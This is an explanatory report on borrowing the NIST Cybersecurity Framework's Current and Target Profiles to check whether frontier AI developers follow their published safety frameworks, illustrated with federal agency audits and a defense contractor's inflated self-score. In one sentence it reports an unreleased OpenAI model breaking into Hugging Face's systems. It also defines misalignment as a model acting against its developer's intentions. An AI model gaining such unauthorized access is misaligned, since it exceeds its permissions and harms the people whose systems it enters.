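# Comparing AI developers' safety commitments with their practice, using the Current and Target Profiles of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

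## The Cybersecurity Framework and AI developers' safety frameworks

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary list of cybersecurity outcomes, with a method for assessing an organization against the list and planning improvements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes it for organizations of every kind. A safety framework is a policy that a company developing frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) writes for itself. It sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

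Checking whether an AI developer follows its published safety framework is much harder than reading the framework. The Current and Target Profiles of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework were made for comparing what an organization does with what it aims to do, so they may be worth borrowing to check AI developers.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama, in Executive Order 13636, told NIST to work with industry on a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, banks, water systems and other services that a country cannot do without. NIST published the first version in February 2014 as the "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (Pascoe, Quinn and Scarfone, 2024) dropped that title and is addressed to organizations of any size or sector. It also gives more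 weight to governance and to the security of suppliers.

The main part of the CSF is its Core, a three-level hierarchy of outcomes. The top level has six Functions. Govern covers an organization's strategy, policy and oversight for cybersecurity risk, and Identify covers its understanding of its assets and risks. Protect covers safeguards, Detect covers finding and analyzing possible attacks, Respond covers acting on detected attacks, and Recover covers restoring what they damaged. The Functions divide into 22 Categories, and the Categories into Subcategories, the most specific outcomes. For example, Govern has a Category for risk management strategy, and one of its Subcategories (GV.RM-02) is that the organization has statements of how much risk it will accept, communicates them and keeps them up to date.

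That Subcategory doesn't specify how long such a statement should be, who should write it, or how much risk is too much. A hospital and a small software company could both achieve the outcome with very different statements. This is deliberate, as NIST (2024) says the outcomes are not a "checklist of actions to perform" and leaves each organization to decide how to achieve them. NIST's separate online resources match outcomes to existing standards and suggest practical steps, none of them mandatory. The framework also offers four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, for describing how rigorous an organization's risk management is. Leaving the means open lets almost any organization use the same list of outcomes, but two organizations can each report the same outcome as achieved even if their cybersecurity differs considerably.

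Companies can choose whether to use the CSF unless an authority over them requires it. NIST notes that government policies and mandates can also lead to adoption, and US federal agencies have had to use the framework since a 2017 executive order. NIST does not certify that organizations meet it.

The Core applies to AI systems as it does to other technology, so an AI developer can use the CSF to check how well it protects its computers and the models stored on them. But none of the Core's outcomes cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon or might work against the people who run it. NIST covers AI risks in a separate document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which has the same three levels. Anyone applying the CSF to safety frameworks therefore has to keep its method but supply different outcomes.

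### Safety frameworks

That content would come from AI developers' safety frameworks, which have a much shorter history. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it says it created as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning its response.

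The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who developed the idea with METR, explains the motive more bluntly. A company that has publicly declared it unsafe to train a model with certain capabilities without certain protections will work hard to put those protections in place. The promise need not be ironclad for this to work, as long as falling short would be embarrassing, which it is only if somebody finds out.

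The idea became something like an industry norm in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have signed since. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without further protection, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

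Not every signatory published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. GovAI also counted twelve in 2026. METR's companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the field as voluntary. However, California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and its law has inspired similar ones in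 New York and Illinois (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

The twelve frameworks differ a good deal. NVIDIA's and Cohere's focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks, and xAI's and Magic's rely on numerical test scores where most of the others use descriptions. METR still found nine recurring elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
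|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, through internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

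A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. Evaluations test whether a model is near a threshold. They are informative only if testers try hard to get the model's best performance, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless. There are two main kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit what users can get out of a model. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model with no safeguards. The governance parts set out who makes decisions and who oversees them.

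Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the "Critical" threshold, for cybersecurity.

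METR's counts record only whether a framework includes an element, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. Every framework has some form of accountability and some way of changing the policy. The elements most often missing are those that could require a developer to give something up. A quarter of the frameworks have no capability thresholds, and a third include no conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

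Many commitments in these documents have an if-then form. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes one about models that Anthropic uses internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment in high-stakes settings than any model it has already analyzed publicly, it will publish an analysis of the new model's risks within 30 days. Misalignment in high-stakes settings means that a model with a good deal of access and trust acts against its developer's intentions.

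Outsiders can see whether Anthropic has published the analysis and what date it carries. But the 30 days run from when Anthropic makes its determination, and outsiders don't know that date unless Anthropic discloses it. If no analysis appears, the reason may be that no model met the condition, that Anthropic has not yet decided whether one did, or that it has missed its deadline.

The frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to Astra's abilities and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company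 that hosts AI models. A developer can also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, which cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone who compares a developer's practice with its framework first has to establish which document and version applied at the time.

### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks. The people who carry out a framework have information about compliance that customers, governments and rival developers lack. To a degree, the company's own directors, senior managers and most of its employees lack it too.

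Their remedy is the compliance review, a check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In the form they propose, an independent outside party carries it out. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework, if the developer followed it, would keep risk acceptably low. (Homewood and colleagues would have an adequacy review look at how the developer carries out the framework as well as at the text.)

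A developer can comply fully with a safety framework that is inadequate. Suppose a company's framework only requires it to test, before releasing a model, whether the model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, and to publish the result. The company does this on time for every model. When one model turns out to give amateurs a great deal of help, the company publishes that result and releases the model the next day. The company would pass a compliance review because it did everything it had promised, but its framework would fail an adequacy review because it allows the release of a dangerous model.

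Conversely, a developer with a demanding framework may miss one of its many deadlines and fail a compliance review, even though its models are safer than those of the company in the example. If outsiders checked only compliance, the easiest way for a developer to pass would be to promise little.

Outsiders have so far found the frameworks' adequacy, at least on paper, easier to examine than companies' compliance, because the texts are public. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative rating of AI companies, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before. It also finds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about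 who has the authority to decide, defects that even perfect compliance would not fix.

Compliance is harder to judge from outside because doing so usually requires evidence that the company holds. By the time Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. In its current policy, Anthropic promises one roughly every year and limits it to the policy's main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". Separately, it provides for outside experts to comment on its Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous it believes its models are. This is closer to an adequacy review, because the experts judge the reasoning and may disagree with the conclusions. However, Anthropic commits to this outside review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and the public version omits too much for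 a reader to assess the conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

Homewood and colleagues also consider two ways to review a safety framework. A reviewer can read it as written and form a judgment, or translate it into a list of separate controls and check each one, much as the CSF does for cybersecurity. An organization using the CSF records the outcomes it achieves now in a Current Profile and the outcomes it is aiming for in a Target Profile, and the gap between them shows what it needs to work on. The organization writes both profiles itself, with access to its own files and staff. Someone outside an AI company has only the published framework and whatever evidence of the company's conduct is available. Can that person still compare the developer's current state with its target well enough to learn whether it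 does what it has committed to do?

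## How a Current Profile, a Target Profile and the gap are written

NIST uses the term "Organizational Profile" for both the Current Profile and the Target Profile. A Current Profile lists outcomes and describes how, or how far, the organization achieves each one. It can also include outcomes that the organization is only "attempting to achieve", so readers have to check each entry to see whether the outcome has been achieved. A Target Profile prioritizes its outcomes and accounts for changes the organization expects, such as new legal requirements or new kinds of attack.

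NIST describes five steps for writing and using the profiles:

1. Decide what the profiles will cover.
2. Gather the information they need.
3. Create the profiles.
4. Analyze the gaps between them and write an action plan.
5. Carry out the plan and update the profiles.

A short guide from NIST (2024) explains each step and includes a template with one row filled in. Organizations can adapt both the steps and the template.

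### Scope and information

The organization starts by writing down the scope of the profile and the assumptions behind it. It decides whether to include every division or only some, and which systems, data, suppliers and threats to consider. It also decides who will write and review the profile, and who will set expectations for reaching the target. One organization can have many profiles. NIST's examples are one for the whole organization, one for its financial systems, and one for protecting those systems from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

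A profile's scope can greatly change the result because it determines which outcomes apply. A bank that profiles only its head office could truthfully report strong security while its branches run computers that nobody has updated in years. Likewise, an AI developer's profile might cover only the models it sells and leave out more capable ones that its own staff use. Readers therefore need to know a profile's scope before they look at its ratings.

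In the second step, the organization collects its policies, its priorities and budget for managing risk, the standards and legal requirements it follows, and descriptions of its procedures and safeguards. Most of this information comes from within the organization. Executives supply the priorities, and managers then write the profiles with the practitioners who run the systems.

An organization can also use a Community Profile, a baseline of outcomes published for a group of organizations. The group may be an economic sector, the users of a technology, or organizations that face the same threat. *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone, 2024), a draft guide to these profiles, recommends that a Community Profile give each outcome a priority, a reason for that priority, and references to standards that help an organization achieve the outcome or assess whether it has.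 It suggests trade associations, nonprofits and government agencies as possible authors. Some communities also decide whether their members must use the profile.

NIST (2025) sought comments on a draft Community Profile for managing ransomware risk. A hospital could adopt such a profile as its own Target Profile. It could also change the priorities or add outcomes, as NIST allows. Unless someone requires the hospital to adopt the profile unchanged, it decides how much to keep. NIST has also drafted a Community Profile on cybersecurity and AI, the Cyber AI Profile. A Community Profile for the safety of frontier models would give outsiders a target that no single developer had written.

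### The template and NIST's example

In the third step, the organization fills in a spreadsheet that has one row for each outcome and shows the Current and Target Profiles side by side. NIST's guide illustrates this with outcome PR.PS-01, "configuration management practices are established and applied", which belongs to the Platform Security Category of the Protect Function.

Configuration management means controlling how computers and software are set up. An organization approves standard settings, called a baseline, for each type of system and has a procedure, called change control, for approving changes. Without these, an employee might switch on a feature that lets attackers in, and nobody else would know.

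| Column | Profile | What the organization records | NIST's entry for PR.PS-01, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices | Current | Policies, procedures and other activities, sometimes with evidence | A written policy on change control that staff do not follow consistently; baselines for the most widely used platforms, without consistent monitoring or enforcement |
| Status | Current | Whether it achieves the outcome, and how far | Partly achieved; some systems do not follow their baselines and others have none |
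| Rating | Current | A score for its current practices | 3 out of 5 |
| Priority | Target | How important the outcome is to it | High |
| Goals | Target | The policies, procedures and responsibilities it wants to have | Enforced baselines on all systems, continuous monitoring, and a decision on every requested change |

The practices column describes what the organization has and does. In the status column, the organization assesses those practices. NIST's example includes their consequences, such as that weak settings may leave some systems easier to attack and that unauthorized changes may go unnoticed. The rating reduces all this to a score. NIST lets the organization use a five-point scale, a percentage, high/medium/low or red/yellow/green. NIST does not define what each point on the scale means, so a 3 at one company may describe better security than a 4 at another.

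An organization sets an outcome's priority separately from its rating. It might rate itself 2 on an outcome that hardly matters to it and 4 on one where failure could put it out of business, and decide to spend its money on the second. NIST calls setting different priorities "the central notion of a Target Profile". The goals in a Target Profile can draw on NIST's catalog of security controls, on other standards, or on new requirements and information about threats.

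Organizations can add or remove columns and add outcomes that are missing from the Core. To profile an AI developer, someone could write outcomes based on a safety framework, such as "the company tests each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons", and fill in the same columns for each outcome.

In NIST's full example, which the table shortens, the organization's configuration management policy (version 1.4, last updated in October 2022) sets rules for change control. However, the people responsible for the organization's systems apply configuration management only informally and don't always follow the change control process. The chief information officer has specified baselines for the most widely used platforms and applications, but the organization does not consistently monitor or enforce their use.

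The practices column of the Current Profile lists both the policy and the conduct that departs from it, so the row contains a mismatch even before anyone looks at the target. The organization would appear to have change control to an outsider who obtained only the policy, but an interview with the system owners or a log of unapproved changes would show otherwise.

The row also mixes two kinds of shortfall. When staff skip the change control process, they break a policy already in force. Some systems also lack a baseline, but nothing in the example indicates that the current policy requires one for them. The organization wants baselines for every system in future. The rating of 3 covers both shortfalls, so a reader who saw only the rating and the goals couldn't tell which part of the gap was a breach of current policy.

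A reviewer can separate policies from practices by splitting the practices column in two. NIST (2026) does this in a draft guide to using AI tools for writing profiles. In its sample instructions, the AI tool enters current policies in one column of the template and current practices in the next. The tool must also list any places where the practices column rests on "documented process rather than observed practice". The list is useful because entries copied from a procedures manual only restate the policies.

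The guide divides the target in the same way, into the policies and procedures an organization needs and the practices it wants. The tool then lists targets it based on best practice because the organization's documents gave no explicit goal, and targets that would need equipment, money or staff that the documents do not confirm. With these lists, a reader can distinguish targets the organization has set and paid for from those an analyst has filled in. NIST illustrates the process with invented records from a fictional bank, including a policy handbook and notes of staff interviews, and does not offer it as a method of assessment or assurance. A reviewer could make the same split between policies and practices without AI, in a table written by hand.

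### From gap to action plan

In the fourth step, the organization compares the two profiles, and any difference between them is a gap. For PR.PS-01, the organization in NIST's example has baselines only for its most widely used platforms and enforces them inconsistently. Its goal is to have baselines on all systems before they go into use, with continuous monitoring that automatically opens a ticket whenever a system departs from its baseline. Designated people would also review each requested change, along with an analysis of its effects, and approve or deny it. The current practices refer to two controls from NIST's catalog, and the goals refer to six.

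The organization compares its people, processes and technology with the practices in standards and in NIST's implementation examples, such as setting up tested baselines that switch on only the functions a system needs. Differences point to possible improvements, but the examples are optional, and an organization that does something else may achieve the outcome another way.

The organization turns the improvements it chooses into an action plan. Each entry has five elements. The action is the change it will make, and the priority determines how soon that action should come relative to others. The owner is the person or team responsible for it. The deadline is when they should finish, and the resources are the staff, money and equipment they will need. NIST doesn't write an action plan for PR.PS-01, but an entry might look like this:

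| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Write a baseline for every system that lacks one |
| Priority | High |
| Owner | Head of IT operations |
| Deadline | June 30 |
| Resources | Two engineers for four months |

The priority of an action need not match the priority of its outcome. NIST advises organizations to weigh benefits, risks and the necessary resources as well as the gap. An organization may therefore postpone a very expensive improvement to an important outcome and immediately make a cheap repair to a less important one.

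An action plan is easier to check than the target it serves. A goal that only says all systems should have enforced baselines can stay in the Target Profile for years without anyone missing a deadline. Once the head of IT operations has agreed to write the missing baselines by June 30, a reviewer can check on July 1 whether they exist. An action plan can still be open-ended, though, because NIST says it may have an overall deadline or be ongoing.

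In the fifth step, the organization carries out the plan, uses the profile to track its progress, and monitors measures of performance and risk. If a risk exceeds what the organization is willing to tolerate, NIST says the organization may update its action plan, its profile or its statement of how much risk it will tolerate. An organization can therefore bring an excessive risk back within its limits by reducing the risk or by raising the limits. Raising the limits can be reasonable, for instance if the old limit would have forced a hospital to shut down a system its patients need. But a reader who sees that a risk is now within limits needs to know whether the organization reduced the risk or raised the limits.

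### Tiers

While the template's ratings apply to single outcomes, the CSF's four Tiers can describe an organization's risk management as a whole. At Tier 1 (Partial), the organization deals with risks irregularly, case by case. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), management has approved ways of handling risk but may not have made them organization-wide policy. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the organization has formal policies, carries them out as intended and reviews them. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), it also learns from past and current events, adjusts quickly to new threats and considers cyber risk when setting its budget.

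Tier 3 is the lowest Tier whose description requires practice to match policy. The organization in the PR.PS-01 example would not meet it for configuration management, because staff do not consistently follow the policy. The organization's rating of 3 out of 5 is on a different scale from the Tiers.

An organization's leaders generally choose the Tier they want it to reach, according to NIST's guide to the Tiers (2024). If they choose Tier 2 for the Identify and Protect Functions, the Current Profile would reflect how well the organization meets the Tier 2 description in each Category of those Functions, and the Target Profile would include any improvements still needed. NIST advises choosing Tiers for the whole organization, a Function or a Category rather than for single Subcategories. It doesn't expect every organization to aim for Tier 4. Higher Tiers make sense when the risks or legal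 demands are greater, or when the benefits justify the cost.

Organizations can rewrite the Tier descriptions or replace them with their own, so, as with ratings, two organizations that both report Tier 3 may mean different things by it. To compare AI developers, a reviewer would have to choose one set of descriptions in advance and apply it to every developer.

### Profiles in the AI Risk Management Framework

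NIST uses the same pair of profiles in its separate AI Risk Management Framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a Current Profile describes how an organization manages AI now and the related risks. A Target Profile describes the outcomes the organization needs to meet its goals for managing AI risk. The organization compares the two to find gaps, then writes action plans to close them in an order that depends on its needs.

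These profiles are more flexible than the CSF's Organizational Profiles. A profile can describe a sector, an industry, an organization or a single application. NIST also has use-case profiles, which fit the framework to a particular setting such as hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles, which cover risks that arise in many settings, such as those from large language models.

The AI framework prescribes no template. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, offers one in its *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*. Authors who use it describe the system, its main capabilities and the conditions in which they expect people to use it, and state whether the profile is current or target. CSET describes a current profile as covering the system's present risks and the measures already in place against them, and a target profile as setting long-range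 goals.

Building a profile around one system suits AI developers in some ways. Many of their commitments apply to a particular model, and a company may test one model thoroughly and rush the next. A company-wide profile would have to average the two. But other commitments, such as having a board committee oversee safety decisions, apply to the whole company, so a reviewer would probably need both kinds of profile.

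NIST is revising the AI framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the changes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which are to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes affects the comparison of current and target states. NIST has therefore set a precedent for applying the method to AI risks, though the framework leaves users to choose the outcomes, evidence and scale.

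### Using the method from outside

NIST designed profiles to help organizations improve. Several features of the method make it less suited to an outside reviewer checking whether an organization has kept its commitments.

NIST describes the Target Profile as "aspirational", so an organization that falls short of its target has done nothing wrong. In the PR.PS-01 example, the gap between 3 out of 5 and enforced baselines everywhere is a list of work to do. A safety framework contains some aims like this, but it also contains rules that the developer says it already follows. If a reviewer puts both in the target column without marking which is which, readers can't tell unfinished work from a broken promise.

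NIST also expects organizations to refine the Target Profile after each round of assessment and planning. This is sensible in cybersecurity, where attackers change their methods and last year's goals may be too weak or no longer relevant. But it also allows an organization to close a gap by lowering the target. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months, tests them every six, and then changes the target to six. A reviewer who compares the company's practice only with the latest target will find no gap. To catch the change, the reviewer needs dated copies of every version of the target. Pascoe and colleagues suggest that communities consider archiving old Community Profiles, and it would also help to archive the targets of individual companies.

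The organization normally rates itself. None of the five steps calls for an independent assessor, although an organization can bring one in, and NIST includes auditors among the people who may use the CSF. Self-rating has advantages because staff know which procedures people skip, and an organization that wants to spend its security budget well has a reason to be honest about its weaknesses. For example, the statement in the PR.PS-01 entry that some changes go untested would help a manager decide what to fix.

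That candor may depend on privacy. Pascoe and colleagues note that organizations generally don't share these profiles publicly. An organization may show a Current Profile to business partners or prospective customers, or give suppliers a Target Profile to meet, but publishing a list of unprotected systems would help attackers. If a company knew critics and regulators would read its ratings, it would have a reason to write 4 where it would privately have written 3.

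Much of the evidence about an AI developer's current state also comes from the developer. Auditors have checked US government agencies' reports about their own cybersecurity, which provides some evidence of how far to trust an organization's account of itself.

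## What outsiders found when they checked security self-assessments

In May 2017, Executive Order 13800 required the head of every US federal agency to manage cybersecurity risk with the CSF or any document that replaced it. A 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), already required an annual independent evaluation of each agency's information security. The agency's inspector general, a watchdog who works inside the agency but is independent of its managers, does the evaluation or hires an audit firm to do it. These evaluators can read internal documents, interview staff and test systems, which outside reviewers of AI companies usually can't do.

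### How auditors rate agencies' profiles

Auditors first rated agencies' profiles in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), using the *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) from CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. For Metric 1, they rate on a five-level scale how far an agency develops and maintains profiles and uses them to set, prioritize and communicate its cybersecurity objectives.

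| Level | What the agency does about its profiles |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad Hoc | Has no formal process for writing and maintaining them |
| 2. Defined | Has policies and procedures that take account of its mission, threats, resources and constraints, and has decided what the profiles will cover |
| 3. Consistently Implemented | Maintains both profiles, assesses the gaps between them, and carries out a prioritized action plan |
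| 4. Managed and Measurable | Measures and reports its progress toward the target, uses the profiles to guide investment, and refines them periodically |
| 5. Optimized | Monitors its objectives almost in real time, adjusts the target when threats change, and uses the profiles to inform outsiders where applicable |

Each US agency writes its own Current and Target Profiles, whereas the UK government assigns its departments a security profile to meet. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, considers Level 4 or above effective.

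Metric 1 therefore measures whether an agency has profiles and uses them. No level requires the auditor to check whether the Current Profile is accurate. An agency could write a Current Profile that greatly overstates its security, report its progress against that profile every quarter, and still meet the description of Level 4. Agencies also get credit at Levels 4 and 5 for revising their profiles, but they don't have to keep the old versions or explain why a target changed.

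Auditors have applied the metric very differently. The last row below is from fiscal 2026 and the others are from fiscal 2025.

| Agency | Profiles | Most specific rating | Whole security program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None | Governance: Level 4 | Level 4, effective |
| Office of Personnel Management | Both, but with inadequate procedures | Metric 1: Level 1 | Level 2 |
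| Health and Human Services | No formal process | Five new metrics together: Level 1 | Not effective |
| National Archives | No guidance for writing them | Governance: Level 2 | Level 2, not effective |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Process judged measurable | Metric 1: Level 4 | Level 4, effective |
| Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council | Not mentioned in the auditors' comment | Metric 1: Level 4 | Level 4, effective |

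The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no profiles eight years after the executive order, yet its governance was rated Level 4. Its managers told the auditors that limited resources and other priorities had delayed the work, according to the NRC Office of Inspector General's *Performance Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Implementation* (2025). CISA's instructions allow such a result because auditors average the ratings within an area, and governance has two other metrics, for risk strategy and staff responsibilities. An agency rated 1 for profiles and 5 on each of the others would average 3.67, and the inspector general could still judge its governance effective.

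In December 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) promised to have both its Current and Target Profiles by June 2026. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General said it would close its recommendation only after seeing evidence, and the recommendation was still open in June.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the federal government, had both profiles and received Level 1. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) explains that OPM's procedures for writing the profiles did not cover its mission, threats, resources and constraints. OPM disputed this, replying that its policies already set out a process and that it had given the auditors the profile document. The auditors answered that the policies showed OPM maintained profiles but gave staff too little guidance on what to consider. Someone who saw only the ratings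 would probably guess that the NRC had profiles and OPM did not.

At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), auditors rated the security program "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row. They recommended that the department create a formal process for current and target profiles and apply it in its divisions and at headquarters. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* still lists that recommendation as unimplemented, with the next update due in April 2027.

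High ratings sometimes come with little explanation. The auditors' comment on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Level 4 mostly repeats the wording of Metric 1. The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, a small body whose office network is a group of laptops on a leased wireless connection, also received a Level 4. The comment on that rating in Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) mentions documented objectives, performance measures and management reviews, but not profiles. Neither comment shows what the agency wrote in its profiles, or whether the auditors compared any of it with practice.

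OMB and the inspectors general had planned a thorough review of the metrics for fiscal 2026. In March 2026 they told auditors to reuse the 2025 metrics instead, so Metric 1 has stayed the same.

OPM's auditors came closer to comparing current and target states. They asked OPM to rate itself on every metric and name the level it hoped to reach by the end of fiscal 2026, then independently assessed its current level. On the ten metrics for governance, suppliers, risks and assets, the auditors' rating matched OPM's goal on six and fell below it on four. The four lower ratings show how much work remained. They do not show that OPM had exaggerated, because the goals were for the following year.

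### When auditors tested the systems

Under other metrics, auditors examined what agencies did, and here they found mismatches that the agencies' own documents would not have revealed.

Under the National Archives' written procedure, staff must disable a user account after 60 days without activity and remove its access after 90. The Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) reports that the audit firm Sikich found 406 of 3,890 accounts still enabled after more than 90 days of inactivity. The accounts of 20 people who had left the agency were also still enabled.

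The agency's IT office said that its staff did not fully understand all of its automated scripts, and that some scripts had re-enabled disabled accounts. An employee who had disabled an account could have honestly reported that the agency followed its procedure. A self-assessment can therefore be wrong even when everyone answers honestly, and a reviewer who interviewed only that employee would have repeated the error.

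Sikich also tried to break into the agency's network, which showed what an attacker could do more clearly than any rating of the agency's policies could have. Its testers exploited weak and reused passwords to get into accounts with administrator access, then used those accounts to create new administrator accounts for the whole network.

Such tests do not always change auditors' ratings. The EPA has a tool that is supposed to stop employees from sending sensitive data outside the agency. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) describes four tests in which auditors, after telling the agency in advance, sent fictitious personal information to a nongovernment email address. The tool failed to block it in three of them.

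The auditors made this a main finding of their report, but they kept the EPA at Level 4 on the metric for preventing data theft. They cited the previous year's Level 4 rating and the lack of major changes since, and called this "negative assurance", which generally means that a reviewer found no reason to think otherwise. An independent rating can therefore be based on old paperwork, just as a self-rating can, so anyone relying on an outside review needs to know which ratings came from a fresh test.

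Outsiders may also judge similar practices more strictly than insiders do. The organization in NIST's PR.PS-01 example gave itself 3 out of 5 for patchy configuration management. OPM had approved settings for most of its systems but lacked them for two. Its auditors rated it Level 1 out of 5, and OPM accepted the finding. The two scales differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

OPM's action plans were also incomplete. The auditors counted more than 740 security controls across 35 systems that OPM had met only partly or not at all, and OPM had 208 open plans for tracking such weaknesses. One plan can cover several controls, so these figures do not show how many weaknesses had no plan. A reviewer would want to match the plans to the controls.

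An audit recommendation can also be closed without any change in practice. In 2025 the NRC's auditors reported that the agency lacked required forms from 27 of 66 software producers. On these forms a producer attests that it develops its software securely. The NRC decided in December 2025 to accept the risk and stop asking for the forms. The following month OMB withdrew the requirement, and the inspector general closed the recommendation. The inspector general's page gives the dates and the reason, which show that the target changed. The word "closed" alone might suggest that the NRC had collected the missing forms.

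### Defense contractors' scores

Companies that handle sensitive information for the US military have less freedom to choose their security target. Their contracts require them to meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements, but many assess their own compliance. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, down to a minimum of −203. It enters its score in a government database.

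MORSECORP, an aerospace engineering company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Department of Justice, MORSECORP left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government had subpoenaed it about its cybersecurity.

In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, a law against seeking government money dishonestly. In *For Better or MORSE* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls it the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one.

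Both scores used the same scale and the same requirements, so they could be compared directly, and they were 246 points apart. If MORSECORP had set its own target, it could have argued that the consultant had measured the wrong thing. The two assessments were 18 months apart, though, so some of the difference could in principle reflect changes in between. It is clearer that the company was slow to correct its score, which it left in the database for eleven months after the consultant told it the score was wrong.

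The consultant's assessment alone did not correct the record. Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, filed the lawsuit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He sued under a provision that lets private individuals act on the government's behalf, and received $851,000 of the settlement. His lawyers told SecurityWeek that the company had inflated its score, had no consolidated security plan and used email services that fell short of government requirements. An outside assessment that goes only to the company under review does not protect customers or the public if the company does not disclose the results.

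The case is also weak evidence of how often contractors exaggerate. It became public because an insider was willing to sue and the discrepancy was enormous. Smaller exaggerations, and those at companies without a whistleblower, would be much less likely to end in a settlement. Estimating how often contractors exaggerate would require outside assessments of a random sample of them.

The military had planned to use more outside assessors through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first phase, which began on November 10, 2025, required contractors to assess themselves. The second, due a year later, would have required many contractors that handle sensitive information to have an accredited outside firm check whether they met the 110 requirements. SecurityWeek reports that for the most sensitive work, the program adds 24 requirements and provides for a government assessment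 every three years.

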